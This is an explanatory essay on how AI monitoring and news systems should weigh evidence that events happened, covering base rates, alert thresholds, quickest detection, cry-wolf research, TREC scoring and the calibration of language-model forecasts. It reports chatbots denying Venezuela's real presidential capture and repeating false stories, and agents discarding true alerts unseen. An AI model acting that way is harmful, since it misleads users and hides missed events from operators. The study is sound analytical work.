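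After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, journalists reported that some chatbots denied it had happened. For a model whose training data ended in 2025, the capture was surprising but far from impossible. US forces had seized Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, 36 years earlier. Suppose the chance of such a capture on any given day is 1 in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The model searches the news and finds the US government and many news agencies reporting the capture. If such reports are a million times as likely when the capture has happened as when it hasn't, the odds that it happened rise to about 100 to 1, a probability of 99%.

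If a model has read those reports and still answers that the capture didn't happen, it is treating the prior as about 1 in 100 million, which the reports would raise to only 1%, or treating the reports as almost worthless. Either way, it gives its prior too much weight against good evidence.

A model that can't search has a different problem. Its training data end too early to mention the capture, whether or not it happened, so the lack of any mention has a likelihood ratio of 1. The model can report that it has no information after a certain date, but it has no grounds to deny the capture. The user's question is slight evidence that the capture happened, because far more people ask why the US captured a president after it has done so.

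In a system that monitors for disasters, such denials mean missed events. They are most likely for the most important events, because those tend to resemble the training data least. If a monitoring agent discards a true alert because the event seems absurd, nobody outside the system sees that decision.

### The tests of August 2026

Two tests published in August 2026 give rather different impressions of current chatbots. For one, NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

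NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. By this strict standard, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they appeared for, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. The comparison between companies is rough, because Google showed a summary for all but three questions and Bing for fewer than half. Google called the questions rare and said that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

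Summaries may do worse because they may rely on a couple of pages, while a chatbot can run several searches and compare what it finds. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries lacked support in the cited sources.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested several models over five months and recorded 39 major errors, many of them involving images. Some models corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others still gave false answers after those articles appeared.

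These findings conflict less than they seem to. NPR's 180 answers included 45 failures, or a quarter, so a list of the failures alone would look at least as bad as Full Fact's. Full Fact's 39 failures could mean a high or a low error rate, depending on how many questions the charity asked.

The timing of the questions probably explains part of any real difference. NewsGuard had already written fact checks of all 15 stories, while Full Fact also asked about claims before it had published anything on them. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The first hours of a breaking story are like this. A system meant to raise an alert before the press does will always face these conditions, so Full Fact's early questions are the better guide to its performance.

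Images are another likely cause. A chatbot could answer NPR's written questions by finding an article, but there may be no article about a new fake picture. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* is about an AI-generated picture of a real incident in which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window. Most of the models in the charity's trial called the picture genuine. The Independent reported on an earlier Full Fact test of Google's image search, in which the AI summaries for at least ten misleading clips failed to recognise fakes or made other false claims. Identical searches also produced different answers.

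Chatbots have probably improved, but we can't tell by how much from comparing NPR's result with NewsGuard's audit of August 2025. In that audit, chatbots gave false information in 35% of answers on average. Euronews (2025) lists rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. The audit covered a different set of chatbots from NPR's test, and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its regular audits also include prompts of the kind a malicious user might write, which NPR's test left out.

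All of NPR's stories were false, so the test couldn't detect chatbots that reject too much. One that called every surprising story false would have done very well on it, and would also have denied Maduro's capture. Take two invented chatbots. The sceptical one rejects 95% of false stories but also 40% of surprising true ones. The trusting one rejects 75% of false stories and 5% of true ones. A test like NPR's would rank the sceptical one first. The table shows how many mistakes each would make on 200 surprising stories:

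| Stories | Sceptical chatbot | Trusting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 180 false, 20 true | 17 | 46 |
| 100 false, 100 true | 45 | 30 |

The sceptical chatbot does better than the trusting one when nearly all the stories are false, but worse when half are true. To compare them fairly, researchers would pair each false story with a real event that seemed just as unlikely, and ask the chatbots about both on the day the posts appeared.

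## How sure should a system be before it speaks or acts?

An alert with an 8.3% chance of being true, like the one in the rare-event example, may be well worth sending to an outbreak analyst but far too uncertain to publish. How probable an event should be before a system reports it or acts on it depends on the harm a false alarm would do and the benefit of a true alert.

Let p be the probability that the event has happened, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss that a true alert prevents. Sending the alert saves L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is better than staying silent when

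p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

A mistaken private note to an outbreak analyst wastes a few minutes, while a correct one may start an investigation days earlier. With C = 1 and L = 100, the note is worth sending above a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, so 8.3% is enough. A false public accusation that a named person has vandalised houses could badly damage that person's reputation. A true one prevents little, since the police and reporters will probably name the culprit anyway. With C = 100 and L = 1, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%, so even a probability of 90% would not justify the accusation.

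Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's model for finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected value. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

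L is the loss that the alert prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm the event causes. An alert about a plane crash prevents almost no loss if it reaches only people who can't help. L also falls once the press has reported the event.

A system's errors may also harm people outside the company that runs it. X lost little by publishing the false item about Klay Thompson, but the item accused Thompson of a crime. A company that considers only the harm to itself will set its threshold too low.

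### Giving the rule to a language model

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes adding a version of this rule to the instructions of language model tests. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). This is the cost rule with L = 1 and C = 9.

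A developer could give a monitoring agent a similar instruction, but the agent might not follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on targets stated in the prompt did not make them behave differently for different targets, and presents a training method meant to fix this. A simpler option is to have the model give a probability and let ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Operators can then see and change the threshold, but the rule works only if the probabilities are accurate.

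### A ladder of responses

A system usually has more choices than publishing or staying silent. The table lists six responses with invented costs. To keep the example simple, each response would prevent a loss of 100 if the event is real.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Minimum probability | Other conditions | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | None | None | Nothing to undo |
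| Search for confirmation | 0.1 | 0.1% | The result could change the next step | Yes, apart from computing costs |
| Ask a human | 1 | 1% | The person has time and can learn something the system can't | Yes, apart from the person's time |
| Send a hedged private alert | 5 | 5% | Recipients can use it before confirmation arrives | Mostly, if a correction reaches all of them |
| Publish | 100 | 50% | The public can act on it, and the reports have independent origins | Rarely, because copies keep circulating |
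| Act | 900 | 90% | Waiting for a human decision would do more harm | Depends on the action |

At 8.3%, the system should search, ask someone and send a private alert, but it should not publish.

Being able to undo a step reduces the harm from a mistake. A city that closes a bridge after reports of an explosion can reopen it 20 minutes later. If reopening it quickly avoids 90% of the loss of 900 from a mistaken closure, the loss falls to 90 and the minimum probability for closing the bridge falls to 47%. Someone who sells shares because of a false headline may have to buy them back at a higher price. Later evidence can't reverse an irreversible step, so a system should prefer a reversible one that prevents most of the same loss.

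The thresholds apply when the system can judge each alert separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes this situation from one in which only a fixed number of cases can get attention. Epitweetr, for example, sent about 365 alerts per working day. If ECDC's experts could have checked only 50, they might have missed the important ones if the tool sent every alert above 1%. The tool should then send the 50 for which a check would prevent the largest expected loss. An alert with a 5% chance of being about Ebola could come before one with a 40% chance of being about a mild stomach bug.

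### When is it worth waiting?

Searching for confirmation takes time. Suppose a system could publish a warning about a fire at a chemical plant. A true warning would prevent 100 units of harm and a false one would cause 20, so publishing is justified when the probability of a fire is above about 17%. The system could instead spend ten minutes checking, which would expose 80% of false alarms but wrongly dismiss 5% of real fires.

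If the probability of a fire is 30%, publishing at once is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20, or 16. If the delay reduces the loss prevented from 100 to 90, checking first is worth 0.3 × 0.95 × 90 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 20, or about 23, so the system should check first. If the delay reduces it to 50, checking first is worth about 11, so the system should publish at once. The two choices are worth the same when the delay reduces the loss prevented by about 34.

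The same calculation for other probabilities gives a range in which checking is best:

| Loss caused by a ten-minute delay | Keep watching | Check first | Publish at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 4% | 4–76% | Above 76% |
| 10 | Below 4% | 4–52% | Above 52% |
| 50 | Below 8% | 8–23% | Above 23% |
| 90 | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |

Checking a report of a fire before publishing it is worthwhile only when the fire's probability falls within a certain range. Below that range, even a positive result wouldn't make the fire probable enough to publish. Above it, the delay and the risk of dismissing a real fire would do more harm than the false alarms that the check would prevent. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, in which Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single treatment threshold with one threshold for testing and another for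 treating without a test.

A ten-minute delay matters very little in most disease outbreaks but a great deal to people downstream of a failing dam. Waiting helps only if it brings new evidence rather than more copies of the first post.

### Quickest detection

Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. A stream of data changes at an unknown time, and the aim is to notice as soon as possible without too many false alarms. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulate a stream whose average rises slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, a CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time, detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

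When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / D

D measures how strongly each new observation distinguishes the changed stream from the ordinary one. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the delay. For the topic that averages 20 posts an hour, this amount depends on the size of the rise and on whether people post independently:

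| Change in average posts per hour | Extra delay for ten times fewer false alarms |
|---|---|
| 20 to 40, independent posts | 18 minutes |
| 20 to 40, clumped posts (variance five times the mean) | 1.7 hours |
| 20 to 25, independent posts | 4 hours |

A strict threshold has little downside when an event causes a large, clear rise in chatter, but a much bigger one when the rise is small or people copy one another.

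Albert Shiryaev's method also uses a base rate. After each observation, it updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alert when that probability crosses a threshold. If the assumptions about the data and base rate are correct, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any hour, and each hour's posts are ten times as likely if it has started. The probability that it has started is 0.99% after one hour of such posts, 9.9% after two, 53% after three, 92% after four and 99.1% after five. The system could send the note to the outbreak analyst after the first hour, but it would have to wait until the fifth to make the accusation. If the later posts only copy those from the first hour, they add no new evidence, and the probability is still below 2% after five hours.

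If operators can't estimate the base rate of an event, they can't calculate the probability that an alert is false. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that they can instead set a minimum average time between false alarms. Among rules that meet this minimum, CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the best by one strict standard, the worst-case delay in detecting a change.

A short average delay isn't always the right goal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that some changes are brief, and that detecting one after it ends may be as bad as missing it. Xie and colleagues report that a simple threshold on the latest observation gives the best chance of detecting a change the moment it occurs, which suits an earthquake detector.

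### Asking people nearby

Organisations such as ProMED and Médecins Sans Frontières can check an unconfirmed report of an outbreak by asking health professionals nearby through EpiCore, a network of more than 3,300 volunteers in 161 countries. Members answer privately and can stay anonymous.

In *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats*, Divi, Mantero and colleagues (2024) count 622 verification requests from 2018 to 2022. EpiCore members answered 398 (64%), 334 of them within 24 hours. In 247 cases (62% of answered requests and 40% of all requests), the requesting organisation judged that it had enough information to confirm the event or call it a false alarm.

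| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 205 | 48 |
| Share answered | 65% | 69% |
| Median time to first answer | 4.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Answered requests that were resolved | 51% | 85% |
| Number resolved | 68 | 28 |

The network seems to have become faster and more useful, but by 2022 organisations were also asking far fewer questions and may have chosen ones that members could answer more easily. The share answered didn't rise steadily, and dropped to 60% in 2019. An earlier study, *Evaluation of the EpiCore outbreak verification system*, covers March 2016 to September 2017, when members answered 61% of 759 requests, with a median wait of six hours.

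In November 2021, local media in Senegal reported a rash among fishermen. EpiCore members in the area replied within 24 hours that the cause was probably environmental rather than infectious. The media reports were accurate, so a system could have correctly stated that fishermen were ill, but it would probably have been wrong to report an outbreak of an unknown infection.

Some answers leave important questions open. In October 2020, media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, and people feared Ebola. Members replied that three other patients with similar symptoms had tested negative. But the three who died had been buried before anyone could take samples, so the tests made Ebola much less likely in their cases but didn't rule it out.

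A request that gets no answer is weak evidence that nothing happened, because EpiCore has few or no members in some areas. A wait of several hours is acceptable for a rash but far too long for a shooting. Divi and colleagues don't report how many of the 247 resolved requests were false alarms, so their figures don't show how often the original rumours were true.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

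False alarms waste time, and they may also make people ignore later warnings. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mostly with US tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as tornado strength and the length of the warning. People in those areas may have stopped taking shelter, but the study didn't measure how people responded to warnings, so another difference between the areas could be responsible.

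*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which people decided, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and they paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that, among the 354 participants, the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to follow later warnings, was significant but moderate.

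In a game played for points, people made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. This suggests that a system with many false alarms may gain more by stating its uncertainty than by removing a few false alarms. However, people may respond differently when their lives are at risk.

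Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. Where the county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 18% lower. But after the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. If people barely notice false alarms, it is hard to see how the alarms could make them complacent, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the result.

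Part of the explanation may be that people mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of respondents described it as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted, while another 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given. A forecaster who warns of a storm that then weakens may lose little of the first group's trust.

Later surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the average share of false alarms in respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The study therefore provides little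 evidence about what happens when false alarms are uncommon.

False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they destroy it. Even a small effect can matter for a system that sends many alerts. Suppose a system is expected to send 50 more true alerts, each preventing a loss of 100, and each false alarm permanently reduces the response to those alerts by 0.1%. Each false alarm then adds 5 to the expected loss. For the note to the outbreak analyst, this raises C from 1 to 6 and the threshold from 1% to 5.7%.

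Tornado warnings may also be a poor guide to chatter alerts. They come from an official agency and concern people's lives, whereas someone who gets too many notifications from an app can turn them off.

### Scoring silence

A test that rewards only detections encourages teams to build systems that send too many notifications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to avoid this in a series of trials at TREC, its conference on search technology. Teams' systems monitored live samples of Twitter for tweets on topics chosen beforehand, and could send up to ten notifications a day on each topic.

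*Overview of the TREC-2015 Microblog Track* (Lin, Efron and colleagues, 2015) describes how systems were scored on the tweets they sent. A highly relevant tweet earned 1 point, a relevant one 0.5, and an irrelevant or repeated one nothing. Credit fell with delay, reaching zero after 100 minutes. A system's score for the day was its average per tweet sent. On days when no relevant tweets appeared, which the organisers later called "silent days", a system scored 1 if it sent nothing and 0 if it sent anything.

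A system that never sent a notification would have scored 0.2471, because about a quarter of the days were silent. Only 13 of the 37 entries beat that score. In 2016 the organisers removed the delay penalty and reported delays separately. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016) reports that a system that sent nothing would have scored 0.2339 that year, that 16 of 41 entries did better, and that the best entry scored 0.2698.

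The organisers had doubts about this rule. They wanted to reward silence because notifications interrupt people, but a score that could only be 0 or 1 made systems hard to tune. The rule also penalises one unnecessary notification on a silent day as much as ten, so a system loses nothing further by sending more after its first mistake.

The 2016 trial also used a measure called "gain minus pain", which is closer to the cost rule:

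score = α × gain − (1 − α) × pain

Gain is the total value of the relevant tweets, and pain is the number of irrelevant ones. With α = 0.5, a highly relevant tweet adds as much to the score as an irrelevant one subtracts, so a system should send a tweet that might be highly relevant only if the probability that it is exceeds 50%. With α = 0.33, the probability must exceed 67%. All 41 entries scored below zero at every setting the organisers tried, and sending nothing would have scored zero, so by this measure users would have been better off without any of the systems.

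In the 2016 trial, systems that waited longer didn't generally send better notifications, and neither did systems that could wait until the end of the day to write a digest. This suggests that many systems weren't making good use of the extra time. It doesn't contradict the theory of quickest detection, because the trial compared different teams' systems and didn't test whether any one of them would have improved by waiting.

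Of the tasks that rewarded silence, the final trial, in 2018, included only the daily digest. *Overview of the TREC 2018 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Sequiera, Tan and Lin, 2018) reports that a system that did nothing would have scored 0.7557. Two of the 11 entries beat that score on the measure with the all-or-nothing rule for silent days, both by 0.0004. Nine beat it on another measure.

In all these trials, assessors judged whether a tweet was relevant and new, not whether it was true. A well-timed tweet that repeated a false rumour about the right topic could earn full marks. To test claims that an event has happened, organisers would also need to include days when people post heavily about something that hasn't happened, and give systems credit for not reporting it as fact.

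## How can the system's probabilities be checked?

Thresholds for alerting or publishing work only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a system sends private alerts at 5%, but the events it calls 5% probable happen only 1% of the time. Its recipients will get about five times as many false alarms for each true alert as they agreed to. Operators can test for this in four steps:

1. Write each claim so that it can turn out false. "There may have been an explosion at the plant" can't. "The fire brigade's log will show an explosion at the plant between 14:00 and 15:00 today" can.
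2. Name the source that will settle the claim, and a deadline, before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Record the probability when the system states it. Sending it to an outside judge, as EMBERS did with its protest forecasts, prevents later edits.
4. After the deadline, group the claims by stated probability and compare each group with its outcomes.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compiled 287 questions in this form. One was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, with the official release of 13 August named as the source. The researchers dropped questions whose outcome they couldn't establish. Dropping them is riskier for a monitoring system, because officials rarely deny a rumour that fades away, and leaving out such claims would make the system look more accurate than it is.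 It is better to decide beforehand that a claim nobody has confirmed by the deadline counts as false.

Here are the results for an invented system that made 300 claims:

| Stated probability | Claims | Expected to be true | Actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 24 (12%) |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 21 (35%) |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 26 (65%) |

The system's 10% estimates are close to accurate, but its 90% estimates are badly overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, weighted by the number of claims at each probability. Here the ECE is (200 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.25)/300, or 0.077.

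### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it didn't. A claim given a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it proves true and 0.81 if it proves false, so lower is better. The 300 claims above have a Brier score of 0.159. Statisticians call the score "proper" because a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it estimates.

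Altogether, 71 of the 300 claims (23.7%) were true. A system that gave every claim a probability of 23.7% would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. It would also be useless, because it would give the same probability to a report of a real factory fire and a joke about one. Its Brier score would be 0.181, which is worse than the first system's.

The Murphy decomposition splits the score into three parts:

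Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

For the first system, the score is 0.0131 − 0.0344 + 0.1807, or about 0.159. Uncertainty is the score a system would get by always stating the base rate. Resolution measures how well a system separates likely claims from unlikely ones, and the base-rate system has none. Changing the first system's stated probabilities to 12%, 35% and 65% would remove the miscalibration and lower its score to 0.146, but it wouldn't improve the resolution.

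A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models, without web access, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions settled after mid-2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The smallest model did worse than that, at 0.234. Always forecasting 0% is useless, but for an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 it scores 0.001, which looks far better than any of these models' scores.

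### Too few events to test

If a system gives each of 1,000 independent claims a 2% probability, about 20 should prove true. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4, so any count from 12 to 28 is unsurprising. If the events actually happen 3% of the time, the count will still be 28 or lower in about 40% of such tests, and the operators won't notice the error. They would need about 1,750 claims to have an 80% chance of noticing it. For the same chance of telling 0.1% from 0.2%, they would need about 10,000.

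Claims about the same storm or the same rumour aren't independent, which weakens the test. If the 1,000 claims come in groups of ten that are all true or all false together, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 14.

The usual summary measures also hide errors in small probabilities. ECE tests often sort claims into ten equally wide probability ranges, the lowest of which runs from 0% to 10%. If the system assigns 1% to half the claims in that range and 9% to the other half, and 5% of each half prove true, the errors cancel and the range looks perfectly calibrated. Narrower ranges at the low end (below 0.1%, 0.1% through 1%, and above 1% through 10%) would reveal the problem, though each needs enough claims.

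The Brier score barely penalises such errors either. A forecast of 0.01% for an event with a 1% chance is too low by a factor of 100 but adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score. A logarithmic score penalises the error much more heavily, and becomes infinite if an event happens that the system gave a 0% chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scores that can emphasise very small probabilities and stay finite when the forecast is zero. The paper is about rare outputs of language models, but forecasts of real-world events raise the same difficulty.

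### Alerts that nobody investigates

To test calibration, operators need to know which alerts were true, and they usually know this only for the alerts that someone investigated. Suppose a system sends 100 alerts, each with a probability of 20%, and 20 are true. Investigators check the 30 that look most plausible and confirm 12. The system appears underconfident because 40% of the checked alerts were true, but the other eight true alerts are among the 70 that nobody checked. Outcomes are also missing for the alerts that epitweetr's experts discarded.

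Events below the alert threshold are even less likely to be recorded. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of the spikes the system ignored. If it ignored 10,000 spikes in a year and an audit of 500 found two real events, the best estimate is that it missed 40, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 144. If it caught 60 events, its sensitivity is probably around 60%, but it could be as low as 29% or as high as 92%.

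Auditing more of the spikes just below the threshold will usually find more events for the same work, but the operators then have to weight the results. If auditors check 400 of the 1,000 strongest ignored spikes and 100 of the other 9,000, each event they find in the first group counts as 2.5 events, and each one in the second counts as 90. The auditors shouldn't see the system's probabilities, which could influence their verdicts.

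An audit of spikes can't find an event that caused no spike, so operators also need an independent list of events.

### Replaying the past

Running the system on old data can supply many more events, as long as it sees only information that was available at the time. Limiting a web search to earlier dates doesn't ensure this. For example, a publisher may replace the preview of a football match with the result but keep the original date.

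In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured the effect on 60 prediction-market questions that had already been settled. They searched three services for pages published before the forecast date. Depending on the service, the results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.137 with one service's filtered results, but 0.224 with results that the researchers had saved from the same service while the questions were still open. A developer who relied on the first figure would greatly overrate the model.

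Operators of a monitoring system should save posts and search results as they arrive, because a later download would leave out posts that people have since deleted and include corrections and repost counts that nobody could have seen at the time. A language model's training data must also end before the events used to test it, since the data may otherwise include the outcomes.

Operators should also report results separately for each type of event. If a system's 70% claims are true 50% of the time for explosions and 90% of the time for outbreaks, the combined results can look perfectly calibrated even though the probabilities are wrong for both types. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, a much larger gap than the one between any two Claude models' overall scores. But the test had only 34 geopolitics questions. Each type should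 also have its own base-rate score for comparison.

### A guarantee about misses

A theorem in Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, connects calibration to misses. The setting is a cheap program that watches a stream and calls a language model when something looks wrong. Suppose that, whatever probability the program states, the true probability is within ε of it, and that the program raises an alert above a threshold θ. If p is the base rate, then

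miss rate ≤ (θ + ε) / p

When the program stays silent, the true probability of an event is at most θ + ε, so the probability that an event happens and the program stays silent is also at most θ + ε. Dividing by p, the probability that an event happens at all, shows that the program misses at most a share (θ + ε)/p of events.

This bound can be useful for a common event. With a base rate of 20%, a threshold θ of 1% and a calibration error ε of at most 1%, the program misses no more than 10% of events. For a rare event with a base rate of 0.1%, the same threshold gives a bound of 1,000% even if calibration is perfect, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, θ + ε would have to be 0.01% or less, a tenth of the base rate.

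The guarantee would still fail with more careful mathematics. If events occur in 0.1% of cases, a system that always assigns a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, but it never reaches a threshold of 1% and so misses every event.

The error ε must also be the largest error at any stated probability, while ECE is an average error. The lowest ECE Wang measured, on simulated data from aircraft engines, was 0.061. Even if that had been the largest error, the bound would guarantee nothing for events that happen less than 6% of the time.

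Operators can get a more informative estimate of the miss rate by adding up the probabilities the system gave for the hours when it reported no event. Suppose it reported no event in nearly all of 100,000 hours, and its average probability for those hours was 0.02%. If those probabilities are right, it missed about 20 events. If events occur in 1 of every 1,000 hours, there were about 100 in total, so the miss rate is about 20%. This estimate depends on tiny probabilities being accurate, so operators still need to check it with a random audit.

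### How well calibrated are language models?

Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tests. Judging whether posts describe something that has already happened is a different task, but both require a model to state a probability based on incomplete evidence.

Good accuracy doesn't ensure good calibration. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally accurate when they could search, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. If the forecasts on the 287 questions were spread evenly over the ten groups, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.06, so GPT-6 Astra's result may reflect little real miscalibration. Claude's ECE is probably too large to be explained by chance.

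Searching lowered the ECE for seven of the eight models that could search. But several models gave a specific unofficial report, such as a launch date circulating on social media, more weight than a newer official statement, which is worrying for a system that reads chatter. Models also applied good evidence to the wrong case, such as by using one coin's production timeline to answer a question about another.

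The average forecast of the four main models in Tao and colleagues' test was as well calibrated as the market price but had only about half its resolution. The researchers used Gemini to diagnose the forecasts that trailed the market badly, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Individual models could be much worse calibrated than the average forecast. Events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability near 5% happened 38% of the time, and a system with an alert threshold of 10% would have raised no alert for them.

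The search service also affects how accurate the probabilities are. Changing it moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by at most 0.027. A calibration test therefore tests the model and its search service together, and operators should repeat it if they change either.

Searching can also make forecasts worse. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models at five points in the life of each of 150 prediction markets. Search helped every model overall but hurt in six of the 50 combinations of model and time. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. All ten models did worst, relative to the market, when the price was within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. These models are now about a year old, but that last result is relevant to a system that watches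 for rare events, because the probabilities it has to estimate are nearly always close to 0%.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers to one set of factual questions was 88% without search and 95% after training to use search. Running code lowered its confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems, perhaps because a program that fails gives clear feedback, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. These results are consistent with the finding that search usually improves calibration. The small model's accuracy rose from 16% to 43% with search, so its confidence could be closer to its accuracy overall even though it was more confident in its mistakes.

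Operators should also ask a model for the probability that the event happened, rather than how confident it is in its answer. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for the probability of each result of a football match and, separately, for their confidence in the forecast. The probabilities were broadly calibrated. The confidence figures couldn't be read as probabilities of being right, but they were useful for ranking forecasts. The result rated most likely occurred 73% of the time in the highest confidence group and 50% in the lowest. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence in their own actions consistently exceeded their success rate.

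Whether AI now forecasts as well as the best humans is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price on some questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 entries had demonstrably beaten that price. A monitoring agent will rarely have a market price to use, because there are no prediction markets for events such as a fire at a particular warehouse.

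The size of an outbreak matters as well as whether it happened. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models data from the growth phase of simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast a range of possible case counts. More capable models did worse because they raised the top of the range to follow the growth, which then stopped. The same happened with real measles data at 12 to 20 weeks ahead, although the more capable models did better at two weeks. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease reduced the problem. A Brier score for "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" wouldn't reveal this problem, because a model could give the same probability whether its upper estimate was 2,000 or two million.

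### What improves calibration?

The simplest remedy is to correct the probabilities afterwards. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to past claims and their outcomes:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a stated 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (about 4.4 to 1). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Operators should fit the correction on one set of claims and test it on another. The correction can't improve how a system ranks events by likelihood, so it won't help a system that can't tell posts about real fires from jokes.

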